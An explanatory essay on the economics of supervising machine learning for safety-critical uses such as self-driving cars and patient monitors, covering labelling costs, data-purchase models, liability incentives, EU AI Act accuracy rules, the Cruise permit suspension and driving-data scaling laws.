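# Cost and accuracy in supervising machine learning for safety-critical use

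## What is traded against what when a safety-critical system is trained?

Supervised machine learning makes software from examples instead of written rules. People collect examples of a task and label each with the right answer, and a training program adjusts a model until its answers come close to theirs. Companies use this method to build much of their narrow AI, which is AI for one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading number plates. People also check the system later, and their examples, answers and checks make up its supervision. Supervision is expensive, so companies buy as little of it as the product allows. This does little harm in a shopping app, but a safety-critical system, whose failure can kill or seriously injure someone, may need far more accuracy than ordinary customers would pay for.

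A driving system has to recognise a pedestrian from cameras and other sensors early enough to brake. A bedside monitor has to recognise a deteriorating patient from heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen while the staff still have time to act. Almost any adult can point out a pedestrian in a photograph, but far fewer people can say whether an hour of vital signs looks dangerous, and their time costs more.

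### How a system learns from labels

A label is the answer attached to one example, such as a box marked "pedestrian" around a person in a street photograph, or a doctor's assessment of a stretch of heart trace. During training, the model, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, takes in an example and produces an answer. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong the answer is. For a pedestrian detector, the score rises with every missed person, misnamed object and misplaced box. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the score, and repeats the process with more examples.

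Both systems can make two kinds of error. A missed event is a danger the system fails to detect, such as a pedestrian the car never registers. A false alarm is a warning or intervention when nothing is wrong, such as when the car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag or the monitor calls a nurse to a patient who has only rolled over. An error rate is the number of errors per case, per hour or per mile, and is hard to interpret without knowing the type of error and the unit.

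Most safety-critical machine learning systems output a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it triggers action. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms. Changing the threshold takes almost no work, but reducing missed dangers and false alarms at once takes a better model or better sensors. A better model usually needs more or better supervision.

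### Why the errors never reach zero

Training seldom reduces the loss to zero, according to the U.S. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Even zero loss would prove little, because it would measure performance only on the training examples. Mathematicians have derived guarantees about performance on new examples, but these rest on assumptions that real use violates.

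The National Academies committee traces the remaining errors of machine vision to several causes. Some pictures are ambiguous because the person is far away or because of darkness or fog. Sometimes the training examples have gaps. Learning methods also do better on common cases than on uncommon ones, because accuracy is averaged over all the examples. If pedestrians in wheelchairs appear in one training picture in a thousand, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. A model may also rely on an accidental cue, as one system for telling bears from dogs did with snow in the background. Finally, the people who label the pictures sometimes leave out a box or draw it in the wrong place, so the model learns from a wrong answer.

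Spending more can reduce some of the uncertainty, but not all of it. The committee distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as more arrives, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the sensors or labels and from things the sensors do not measure. A company can also reduce some aleatoric uncertainty by using a better camera or labelling more carefully, but buying more labels cannot supply information the camera does not capture, such as what is around a corner.

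A model's accuracy holds only for conditions like those it was trained on. Engineers therefore define an operating domain, the set of roads, weather, patients or other conditions in which the system may be used. A driving system's domain might be motorways by day in good weather. The system can fail if it leaves this domain or if its training data cover the domain poorly. The committee describes medical imaging systems that learned from the patients of a university hospital and then did worse at hospitals with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Even when the data cover the domain well, something new can appear, such as a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the training pictures were taken. Someone then has to notice it, collect examples, retrain the model and test it again, so spending on supervision continues for as long as the system is in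 use.

### What goes on the bill

Developing and running a safety-critical system has six main costs: collecting data, labelling it, having experts review the labels, computation, testing, and paying people to monitor the system in use. Companies rarely publish these costs. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, estimate them for software that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain scans of stroke patients, multiplying the minutes each activity takes by the pay of whoever does it. They estimate that each training scan costs 25.22 Canadian dollars, with labelling making up nearly two-thirds of the total: 2.68 to fetch the scan, 1.07 to clean it up, 16.28 for a radiologist to label it, and 5.18 for an engineer to set up and monitor the training.

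The 835 training scans come to about 21,000 Canadian dollars, and 344 test scans add nearly 9,000. Hosting the finished software on a rented cloud machine, with a regular monitoring job, costs about 8,050 a month. On these figures, the total hosting cost exceeds the whole development cost in the fourth month.

Idoko and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration, and some of them look too low. They assumed 22 minutes of labelling per scan, based on earlier literature. They left out the computing power used in training because the model's developers owned their hardware. They also valued the radiologist's time at 44.61 Canadian dollars an hour, the same as that of the technologist who runs the scanner, while an emergency physician in the same study earns 130.24. At the emergency physician's rate, labelling would cost about 48 dollars per scan, or 84 percent of the cost of a training scan.

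Doctors also check the software's findings on each patient, and Idoko and colleagues count that as a cost of the system. They multiply the checker's pay rate by the review time, and assume that a worse model's findings take longer to check. Spending less on training can therefore slightly raise the cost of reviewing each patient's results.

For driving, the usual unit of labelling is one object in one image. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from 2018 and 2023 of 15 to 40 seconds and $0.02 to $0.08 to trace an object's outline. At those rates, outlining the million cars in a set of 100,000 images with ten cars each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 and take roughly 4,200 to 11,100 hours, or two to five and a half years for one person working full-time. If the low price goes with the short time and the high price with the long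 one, the customer pays about $5 to $7 per hour of work.

The outlines may be a small part of a driving company's spending on data. In an invented example of a self-driving startup, Mahmood and colleagues put the cost of each real image at about $5, which covers drivers to record the video and people to label it. At that price, 100,000 images cost $500,000, and outlines at the prices above would be 4 to 16 percent of the total. The balance is reversed for the stroke software, because the hospital already owns the scans and the specialist's judgement is scarce.

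### What a doctor's label costs

In a study from Heidelberg University Hospital, *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) timed eight radiologists as they read written reports of chest scans and filled in 14 fields about blood clots in the lung. At their average pace, labelling 2,923 reports would take 32.8 hours and cost €1,229.50 in wages, or €0.42 a report. The radiologists got every field right in 95.0 percent of the reports.

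That is about three euro cents a field, close to the price of outlining a car. But the comparison understates the cost of medical annotation, because the hard part, reading the scan, was already done when the radiologists began, and five of the eight were still in training and paid on German wage scales. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* uses a 2024 survey of American radiologists' pay to estimate a rate of about $284 an hour, or $4.74 a minute. At that rate, the Heidelberg job would cost about $9,300.

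Doctors need minutes per image when they have to study the image itself. *S-Chain* (2025), a collection of brain images, estimated that three doctors would need 600 hours to annotate 12,000 of them. In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, nuclear-medicine doctors took slightly longer per scan to mark areas of poor blood flow in the lungs. Labelling text can also be expensive. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, paid physicians with at least five years of practice a flat fee per item and had a third, senior physician settle disagreements. Costs are intermediate for work that requires patience more than a medical degree. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* paid research assistants $15 to $20 an hour to read hospital notes and determine whether a patient had come from a care home.

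| Item labelled | Who labels it | Time per item | Price per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of one object in a driving image | Paid annotators | 15–40 seconds | $0.02–0.08 | Mahmood and colleagues |
| Hospital admission note, one question | Research assistants | 2.5 minutes | $0.63–0.83 | *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* |
| Written scan report, 14 fields | Radiologists | 40 seconds | €0.42 (about $3.20 at US pay) | Fink and colleagues |
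| Medical text | Experienced physicians | not reported | $4 | *ProMedical* |
| Brain image | Doctors | 3 minutes | about $14 at US pay | *S-Chain* |
| Lung scan | Nuclear-medicine doctors | 3.5 minutes | about $17 at US pay | *On the construction of a large-scale database* |

The prices marked "at US pay" are the reported time multiplied by the American radiologist's pay of $4.74 a minute. They are rough because many projects hire trainees or doctors in countries with lower wages.

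Labelling 100,000 medical images at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, which is within the range for 100,000 street images with ten cars apiece. At American radiologists' pay, it would cost $1.4 million, 18 to 70 times as much as labelling the street images. Because the hours are similar, nearly all of the difference comes from the labellers' hourly pay.

Rechecking a label can be quick when the question is simple. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of label errors in standard test image collections, eleven quick judgements on one object took 16.5 to 21 seconds in total, about as long as tracing a single outline. Expert review of a medical image takes far longer, because each additional opinion requires another few minutes of a specialist's time.

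### Time and delay

Cost here means money, working time and delay in reaching the market. In the driving case, a company can often avoid delay by paying for more annotators. Fifty would finish the million outlines in two to six weeks of full-time work. Adding specialists is harder. At a hospital in Seoul, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a detector for eye damage caused by diabetes. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, they argue that the ophthalmologists' availability constrained the project more than the price of a label did. Two ophthalmologists, fitting the work around their patients, increased the number of labelled images from 81 to 481 over eight rounds. In the lung-scan project, five of the eight trainee specialists dropped out, either because their labels were not good enough or because their schedules did not allow them to continue.

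Collecting too little data also causes delays. Mahmood and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 51 percent of engineering teams reported delays for this reason. The National Academies committee wants a separate team to specify and collect the test data, so that the people who built the system do not also choose the data used to test it. A company that follows this advice pays for two data collections and has to organise both before launch, which adds further delay.

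### Average accuracy and harmful errors

How much supervision a company needs depends on how it measures accuracy. Suppose a bedside monitor predicts once an hour whether a patient is about to deteriorate, and five of every 1,000 predictions come shortly before a real deterioration. A monitor that never sounds an alarm would be 99.5 percent accurate and miss every patient who needed help. The measure that matters for safety is the rate of harmful errors, meaning how often the system makes mistakes that lead to injury, weighted by how bad the injury is. False alarms count too, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash behind it.

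Machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on average performance. Safety engineers care about the worst case, as Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, pointed out at a webinar in 2025. At the same event, committee chair George Pappas said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", or one in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). That is 30 million times lower than the 3 percent error rate of a system with 97 percent accuracy.

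The two figures in this comparison measure different things. The National Academies committee takes its 95 percent from ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph and confusing two breeds of dog counts as a full error. The one in a billion is a failure rate for critical subsystems in conventional safety engineering. A wrong answer about one picture usually does not cause a collision. A car camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a model with a 3 percent error rate gets about 1,000 of those wrong. Most of these errors do no harm, because a correct answer follows a tenth of a second later.

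The gap does not close by itself over successive pictures, because the errors in them are far from independent. If they were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian six times running would be 0.03 to the sixth power, which is below one in a billion. But a model that misses a person in a dark coat at night will probably miss the same person in the next picture, for the same reason. The misses are concentrated in situations that the training data covered badly, and an average over all pictures hides them. So the factor of 30 million is a poor guide to how many more labels a company must buy, though the worry behind it is sound.

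Other industries show that very low rates of harm are possible. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Aircraft makers reached that level with redundancy, strict specifications and heavy testing. Measuring such a low rate in a learned system is itself a hard problem. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close the gap between learned systems and this level of safety through statistical learning alone.

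A company that builds a safety-critical system can trade off more than labelling cost and accuracy. The National Academies committee describes the accuracy target for a learned component as a compromise between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. The company may spend money saved on pedestrian labels on a second type of sensor, or on a simpler backup that takes over when the main system fails. It can also shrink the operating domain, as safety engineers have long done, and sell a product that works in fewer places. Or it can make the system more cautious, so that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and checks again as it gets closer, which makes the journey longer.

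## Why might a company stop short of the accuracy that safety needs?

Each further batch of supervision costs a company money, but so does going without it, through lost sales, lawsuits or trouble with regulators. A company that minimises its own costs buys another batch only if it saves more than it costs. The resulting system can be much less accurate than would be best for everyone, even if nobody in the company is careless.

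### A price, a target and a penalty

Mahmood and colleagues model the decision mathematically. A company has q labelled examples and wants its system to reach a target score on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. In each of a fixed number of rounds, it decides how many more examples to buy at a price c each, retrains the system and measures the score again. It stops once the system reaches the target. If the rounds run out first, the company pays a penalty P, which represents whatever it loses by missing the target.

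Suppose the company knows D, the smallest number of examples that reaches the target. The data it still needs then cost c × (D − q). According to the paper's Theorem 1, if the penalty P is smaller than this cost, the cheapest choice is to buy nothing and accept the penalty. Otherwise, the company should buy exactly the missing examples. Buying only some of them costs money without removing the penalty, and buying extra examples costs money for no benefit, so the company only needs to compare buying nothing with buying D − q examples.

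The paper's example is an invented self-driving startup that pays about $5 for each real image and has five years to build an object detector with a mean average precision of 95 percent. This score combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. If the startup misses the target, it cannot deploy the detector and loses $1,000,000 in revenue, the price of 200,000 images. If it needs 150,000 more images, it should spend the $750,000 and come out $250,000 ahead. If it needs 250,000 more, they would cost $1,250,000, so it does better to give up and lose the $1,000,000. Money already spent makes no difference, because the theorem includes only the cost of the data still missing.

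The break-even point depends only on the ratio of penalty to price. If the price fell to $2.50 an image, or the penalty doubled, the startup would buy up to 400,000 images. Cheaper labelling can therefore give a company a more accurate system as well as a smaller bill. Expensive labelling has the opposite effect. At American pay, a doctor's three minutes on a brain image would cost about $14, so a $1,000,000 penalty would justify only about 70,000 images.

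The calculation does not include safety. The target is whatever score the company has to reach, and the penalty is whatever the company loses by missing it. The penalty is also the same for every miss, so the startup loses as much with a detector that scores 94.9 percent as with one that scores 60 percent. Real losses usually grow with the size of the shortfall. A company in that position would still weigh the cost of data against its own losses, but it would buy some data and stop when the next batch cost more than the loss it prevented.

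### When the company does not know how much data it needs

Nobody knows D in advance. Engineers usually estimate it by training on portions of the data they have, fitting a curve to the scores and extending the curve to the target. These curves flatten out, so a small error in the predicted score becomes a large error in the estimated amount of data. Mahmood and colleagues show this on ImageNet, where their model needed 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy. Two fitted curves were each less than 6 percent off at that size, but the optimistic one put the requirement at 580,000 images and the pessimistic one at 3 million. At $5 an image, buying 3 million would waste $10.5 million.

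They therefore treat D as uncertain and work with its probability distribution. With only one round, the company should keep buying data as long as the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the next example is the one that reaches the target, exceeds the price of that example. This is equivalent to choosing an acceptable risk of falling short and buying enough data to get down to it. A larger penalty means a smaller acceptable risk.

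Suppose the driving startup expects to need 100,000 more images, with a standard deviation of 20,000 and a bell-shaped distribution. If it buys exactly 100,000, it spends $500,000 and has an even chance of missing its target, which costs another $500,000 on average. The total is $1,000,000, the same as giving up. The best purchase is about 133,000 images, which costs $666,000 and cuts the risk of missing to about 5 percent, for an average total of roughly $714,000. If the penalty were $10 million instead of $1 million, the startup would buy about 154,000 images and accept a 0.3 percent risk. In this simplified case, a tenfold increase in the penalty raises spending on data by only 16 percent.

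Uncertainty about how many images are needed can also make giving up the better choice. With a standard deviation of 60,000 images, the startup would do best to buy about 145,000, but it would still miss the target nearly a quarter of the time, and its average total cost would be about the same as if it had bought nothing. With any more uncertainty it should buy nothing, even though the expected requirement is 100,000 images and, if it knew the requirement exactly, it would give up only at 200,000. Mahmood and colleagues prove that when the uncertainty is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, a company should buy nothing if P is less than cσ√(2π), whatever the expected requirement. For the startup, that limit is a standard deviation of about 80,000 images.

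Buying data in several rounds helps, because the company can retrain after each batch and see how far it is from its target. The paper's method, Learn-Optimize-Collect, refits the curve 500 times to random resamples of the measured scores. Each fit gives an estimate of D, and together the fits give an estimated distribution of D. The method then chooses the purchases with the lowest expected cost, including the penalty, over the remaining rounds. It repeats these steps after each round.

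Mahmood and colleagues compared the method with plain extrapolation on six image collections, giving each method one, three or five rounds. They tried a range of targets and counted how often each method failed to reach the target in time. Plain extrapolation missed more than 30 percent of the targets in 15 of the 18 combinations of collection and rounds. Learn-Optimize-Collect missed fewer than 10 percent in 12 of them. Two of the collections consist of driving data:

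| Driving collection | Rounds | Targets missed, extrapolation | Targets missed, Learn-Optimize-Collect | Average overspend, Learn-Optimize-Collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| BDD100K | 3 | 31% | 0% | 72% |
| BDD100K | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes | 1 | 95% | 52% | 16% |
| nuScenes | 3 | 71% | 0% | 9% |
| nuScenes | 5 | 62% | 0% | 4% |

Overspend is measured against the cheapest purchase that would have reached the target, and it excludes failures. Extrapolation mostly failed on these two collections, but when it succeeded, it overspent by 3 percent or less. On BDD100K, the more cautious method cost about three times the minimum with a single round and about a third more than the minimum with five.

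The researchers simulated these purchases, reading the system's score after each one off a curve drawn through real training results instead of retraining it. They also kept the model and training method fixed, whereas companies change both. The size of the penalty is a more important assumption for whether companies stop short. In the driving tests it equalled the price of ten million images, so giving up was never the cheaper choice. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how to reach a target that a company badly wants to reach, but they provide little evidence of how strong that motivation is in practice.

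### Harm that the company does not pay for

In the startup example, a detector that falls short of its accuracy target never goes on the road, so it endangers nobody. The danger arises when a company can sell the system anyway, perhaps because its customers accept lower accuracy than safety requires.

Suppose a driving company's system is good enough to sell. Another 400,000 images at $5 each, or $2 million in all, would lower the chance of a fatal crash over the system's working life from 30 to 10 percent. If such a crash does $20 million of harm, the images would prevent $4 million of expected harm. (All these numbers are illustrative.) Buying them is worthwhile for society as a whole, but if the company expects to bear only $1 million of that harm, through damages and lost sales, it saves money by not buying. The other $3 million falls on pedestrians, passengers and their families.

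With these figures, buying more data benefits both the company and society if the system needs fewer than 200,000 further images. Above 800,000, buying benefits neither, because the data cost more than the harm they prevent. Between those two points, the company stops buying even though society would benefit if it continued. Making the company bear all of the harm would remove this gap.

Negligence law is one way of doing this. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil states the best-known economic version of the rule, from the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of injury p times the size of the loss L, or B < pL. In the example, B is the $2 million for images. The images reduce the probability of a $20 million loss by 20 percentage points, so pL is $4 million. A company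 that skipped the images would be negligent, and a court that applied the rule perfectly would make it pay for the crashes they would have prevented, so buying the images would be cheaper.

Even a perfect negligence rule leaves some harm uncompensated. Once the company has bought the images, a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash remains, or $2 million of expected harm. The company took every precaution that was worth its cost, so it owes nothing and the victims bear the loss. Weil's core objection is that the Hand formula lets people impose reasonable risks on others without paying for them. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. It would still buy the images, because $2 million for data plus $2 million for the remaining crashes is less than the $6 million it would expect to pay without them. But it would also have to cover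 the remaining harm in its prices, which would give it a reason to run fewer cars where they do more damage than their service is worth.

Adding up everyone's costs and losses can also hide who bears them. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues that when many people are involved, courts should compare burdens and losses person by person, starting with the highest individual burden and the highest individual expected loss. Suppose more pictures of wheelchair users would cost $2 million and prevent $1 million of expected harm, so the ordinary formula does not require them. If the company passes the cost on to 100,000 buyers, each pays $20, while 1,000 local wheelchair users each face an expected loss of $1,000. A person-by-person comparison could well require the pictures.

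Under both versions, an injured person who claims that a company should have bought 400,000 more images has to show how much those images would have improved the system's accuracy. That figure is hard to get, and the ImageNet curves suggest that even the company's own engineers may not know it.

### Does safety already pay?

The penalty for an unsafe system is probably already high. People injured by a driverless car have no driver to blame, so more of the claims reach the manufacturer. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, assess what juries are likely to do and conclude that manufacturers are right to worry about liability, a worry they describe as one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, models accidents between automated and human drivers and finds that several familiar negligence rules can handle them. On that view,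 courts may not need a new kind of law to give companies the right incentives.

Heavier liability does not always make people safer, either. An essay from the Cato Institute notes that human drivers speed, drink and fall asleep, and predicts that fully driverless cars will be substantially safer. If a system already causes fewer deaths than the drivers it would replace, delaying it for another year to collect data means more people die. Counting those deaths would make the images in the illustration above less worthwhile. The essay proposes replacing the current mixture of product liability, claims against drivers and no-fault schemes with a single comprehensive system.

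Damages are only part of the penalty. A regulator can suspend a permit and stop a whole fleet at once, which may cost the company far more than compensating one victim. A company may also have to recall its product, as Waymo did with its robotaxis in both 2025 and 2026. A recall can be expensive if it means replacing parts, but much less so if a software update can fix the fault. Reputation matters most when the public can see the errors. A robotaxi that hits someone in a city street will be on the news, but if a bedside monitor misses a deterioration and the patient dies, staff may put the death down to the illness, so reputation is probably a weaker incentive for monitors than for cars.

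Insurance can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to improve accuracy. If the insurer can measure how safe a system is and charges accordingly, the company is rewarded immediately for buying more data. If the premium is the same for an accurate system and a mediocre one, the insurer takes over the cost of crashes and the company loses much of its reason to prevent them. Accurate pricing is difficult for a new product with few past claims.

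Competition makes delay more expensive for the company. Suppose that collecting the 400,000 images delays the launch by six months, and that the company loses $300,000 of profit to a rival in each of those months. The company's cost rises from $2 million to $3.8 million. Society's cost hardly changes, since the rival gains what the company loses. Even a $3 million penalty would now be too small to make the company pay for the images.

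Slow and uncertain court cases reduce the penalty a company expects. Suppose injured people win only half of the cases they should win, and the company pays five years later. If it discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, it would count a $20 million award as a cost of about $6.2 million when deciding on the data. The 20-point reduction in risk is then worth about $1.24 million to the company, less than the images cost.

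Limited liability has a similar effect on small companies, because their owners can usually lose only what they put in. A startup with $5 million in assets cannot pay $20 million in damages, so the expected payment that the images would prevent falls from $4 million to $1 million. A large car maker would have to pay in full, and it also has an established brand to protect. The claim that safety already pays is therefore much more convincing for rich companies whose failures are public than for a small supplier whose software sits inside somebody else's product.

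### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

A law can set the target directly, so that safety depends less on what the company expects to lose in court. The EU's AI Act does this loosely, without a minimum figure. Its *Article 15* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their use. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how developers measured it. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and backup systems can count towards robustness.

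The duty to publish an accuracy figure may matter more than the word "appropriate". A hospital choosing between two monitors can compare the figures their makers declare. If a monitor then misses far more events than the figure in its instructions implied, an injured patient has a starting point for showing fault. But if the declared figure is an average, it can be high even when the monitor performs poorly on the sickest patients.

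The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as cars and medical devices.

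For those products, Article 15 applies through the sector's own law, in a different way for each of the two running examples. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* puts medical devices in Section A of the Act's list of product laws. High-risk systems in that group must meet the Act's requirements as well as the existing device rules. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where device law already protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where, so a monitor's maker cannot yet be sure how much the Act will add to the device rules it already follows. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews such devices under separate rules.

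Automated vehicles in the EU come under type-approval law, which governs whether a manufacturer may sell a model of vehicle (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Vehicle law is in Section B of the list, and most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain detailed rules for vehicles that concern AI safety components. The accuracy duty will apply to car makers only to the extent that those rules include it.

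The Omnibus also changed what counts as a safety component. A system can now qualify because its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the developer determines that purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. A developer would therefore find it hard to exclude a lane-keeping feature that could steer a car into oncoming traffic by describing it as a convenience.

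An exemption for older products may weaken the incentive to improve them. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, provided the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company with a mediocre monitor on the market could have a reason not to retrain it on better data, if regulators would treat retraining as a significant change that triggers the full set of duties.

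Fines for breaking the Act are also part of the penalty, but the Omnibus lowered the maximum for small mid-cap companies, which Orrick describes as having fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Each fine has a ceiling set as both a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, and the lower of the two now applies to these companies. This keeps a fine from ruining a modest business, but it also weakens the deterrent for companies that limited liability already shields.

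### Cruise and the loss of its permit

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, tests whether regulators can make the penalty large. California originally allowed Cruise 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. In August 2023, the state halved that number after a crash with a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a hit-and-run victim 20 feet along the street, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

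Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment, with immediate effect and no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The department's legal grounds, listed in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023), were that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation, that the company had misrepresented safety information, and that its testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public. KQED reported that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the October collision. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, reported that the company grounded its entire driverless fleet within days of the suspension.

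This is strong evidence that safety is already in a company's financial interest. The state acted without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, and the penalty fell on the whole business instead of being scaled to one person's injuries. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The suspension was probably not the only reason, but it had taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road while rivals kept running theirs.

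The threat of losing the permit had not prevented the accident, though. Cruise knew that California could suspend the permit, and had already lost half of its permitted fleet in August. It may have thought a full suspension unlikely, or may have believed its cars were safer than they were. The case does not show which explanation is right, or whether more training data would have prevented the dragging.

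It is also hard to say how much of the penalty was for the accident and how much for the way Cruise reported it. A regulator can punish only the failures it learns about, so a company can lower its expected penalty by improving its system or by revealing less. Revealing less is cheaper if it works. California treated misrepresentation as grounds for suspension in its own right, which made concealment riskier and spending on accuracy more attractive by comparison.

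## How much accuracy does more training data buy?

The driving startup in the previous section estimated how many images it needed by extending a curve. The shape of that curve determines how quickly further accuracy becomes expensive. Two 2025 studies, one by the chipmaker NVIDIA and one by Waymo, measured such curves for driving software using thousands of hours of recorded driving.

### The scaling law

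A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the amount of data or computation used to train it. For data, engineers often use this form:

y = e + b·x^c

Here y is the error on test examples and x is the amount of training data. Engineers choose the constants b, c and e to fit the curve to their measured results. The exponent c is negative, so the term b·x^c shrinks as x grows. (This c is unrelated to the price c of an example in the previous section.) The constant e is the error that remains however much data the company collects.

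Suppose c is −0.4, close to the value NVIDIA found. Doubling the data multiplies the removable error, b·x^c, by 2^−0.4, or 0.76, so each doubling removes 24 percent of the removable error that is left. A company with 16 hours of driving can double its data by recording 16 more, but a company with 4,096 hours has to record another 4,096, and its error falls by less because it has less removable error left. Halving the removable error takes 5.7 times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 316 times.

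### What 8,192 hours of driving bought

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small neural network on NVIDIA's own recordings from more than ten countries. The network takes a front-camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn", and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The correct answer is the path the recorded car took, so nobody has to draw boxes around objects. The researchers built ten training sets, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and tested the network on roads in areas separate from those used for training.

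The distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds averaged 93.6 centimetres with 4,096 hours of training data and 91.2 centimetres with 8,192 hours. The last doubling cut the error by 2.4 centimetres, or 2.6 percent.

Naumann and colleagues rescaled the errors so that the largest was 1, then fitted the curve with x in hours and obtained b = 1.358, c = −0.396 and e = 0.543. At 8,192 hours, x^c is 0.0282. Multiplying by b gives a removable error of 0.0383, and adding e gives a total of 0.5813. To lower that total by 1 percent, the removable part must fall from 0.0383 to 0.0325. Solving for x gives about 12,400 hours, or 4,200 more than NVIDIA had. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

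| Reduction in error | Removable error left | Further hours, from the published constants | Further hours, Naumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 4,200 | about 4,000 |
| 2% | 70% | 12,200 | not given |
| 3% | 54% | 29,800 | about 29,000 |
| 4% | 39% | 78,500 | not given |
| 5% | 24% | 289,000 | 273,000 |
| 6% | 9% | 3.6 million | not given |

Rounding in the published constants would explain the small differences between the last two columns. Going from a 4 percent to a 5 percent reduction in error takes about 211,000 hours, 50 times as many as the first 1 percent. The starting point matters just as much. On the same curve, a company with only 512 hours could lower its error by 5 percent with about 690 more.

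Even unlimited data would remove only the 0.0383, which is 6.6 percent of the total error. The average error would fall from 91 centimetres to about 85. If an hour of driving cost $50 to record (an illustrative figure), a 3 percent improvement would cost $1.5 million and a 5 percent improvement about $14 million. A company facing a large enough penalty would pay for either, but no penalty could justify buying data to reach a 7 percent improvement, because on this curve data alone cannot achieve it.

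The largest possible improvement from more data also depends on how a company measures error. Naumann and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the miss rate, the share of predictions that are more than two metres off after three seconds. Their constants for that curve (b = 1.925, c = −0.399, e = 0.352) imply a largest possible improvement of about 13 percent, twice that for average distance. Large misses probably matter more for safety than a few centimetres on an ordinary stretch of road, so the average understates what more data could still do for safety.

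### How far to trust the curve

Predictions from such curves have often been too optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve to results up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reduce the error to 91.2 centimetres. The network needed 8,192 hours, 71 percent more. For turns, a slightly different curve predicted 2,789 hours, but the network needed 8,192. The only forecast that was too pessimistic was one for lane changes, which gave 10,000 hours instead of 8,192.

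The estimated floor also changes with the number of training sets used to fit the curve. The curve fitted to the five smallest, which go up to 256 hours, had no floor, and extending it to 8,192 hours would have given an expected error of 69 centimetres. The floor was between 77 and 81 centimetres with six to eight training sets, and about 85 with all ten. If it keeps rising as data are added, even 273,000 hours will not be enough for a 5 percent gain. But the last doubling cut the measured error by 2.6 percent, compared with only 2.0 percent on the final curve, so the curve may flatten too early. The 6.6 percent ceiling is therefore a rough figure.

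This limit also applies to only one network with one camera. When the researchers replaced the image-processing part with a larger one, raising the total from 18.4 million adjustable numbers to 31.5 million, the larger network matched the old one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 percent less. Training the small network on all 8,192 hours took eight processors about a day, so the extra computation for the larger one would probably cost far less than 5,000 hours of driving. However, the larger network needs more computing power in every car.

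Adding left and right cameras made almost no difference to the average error, but with 512 hours of training data it cut the error on turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 percent. Those manoeuvres make up only 8 percent of the data, so errors on them have little effect on the average, and errors in rare dangerous situations have even less.

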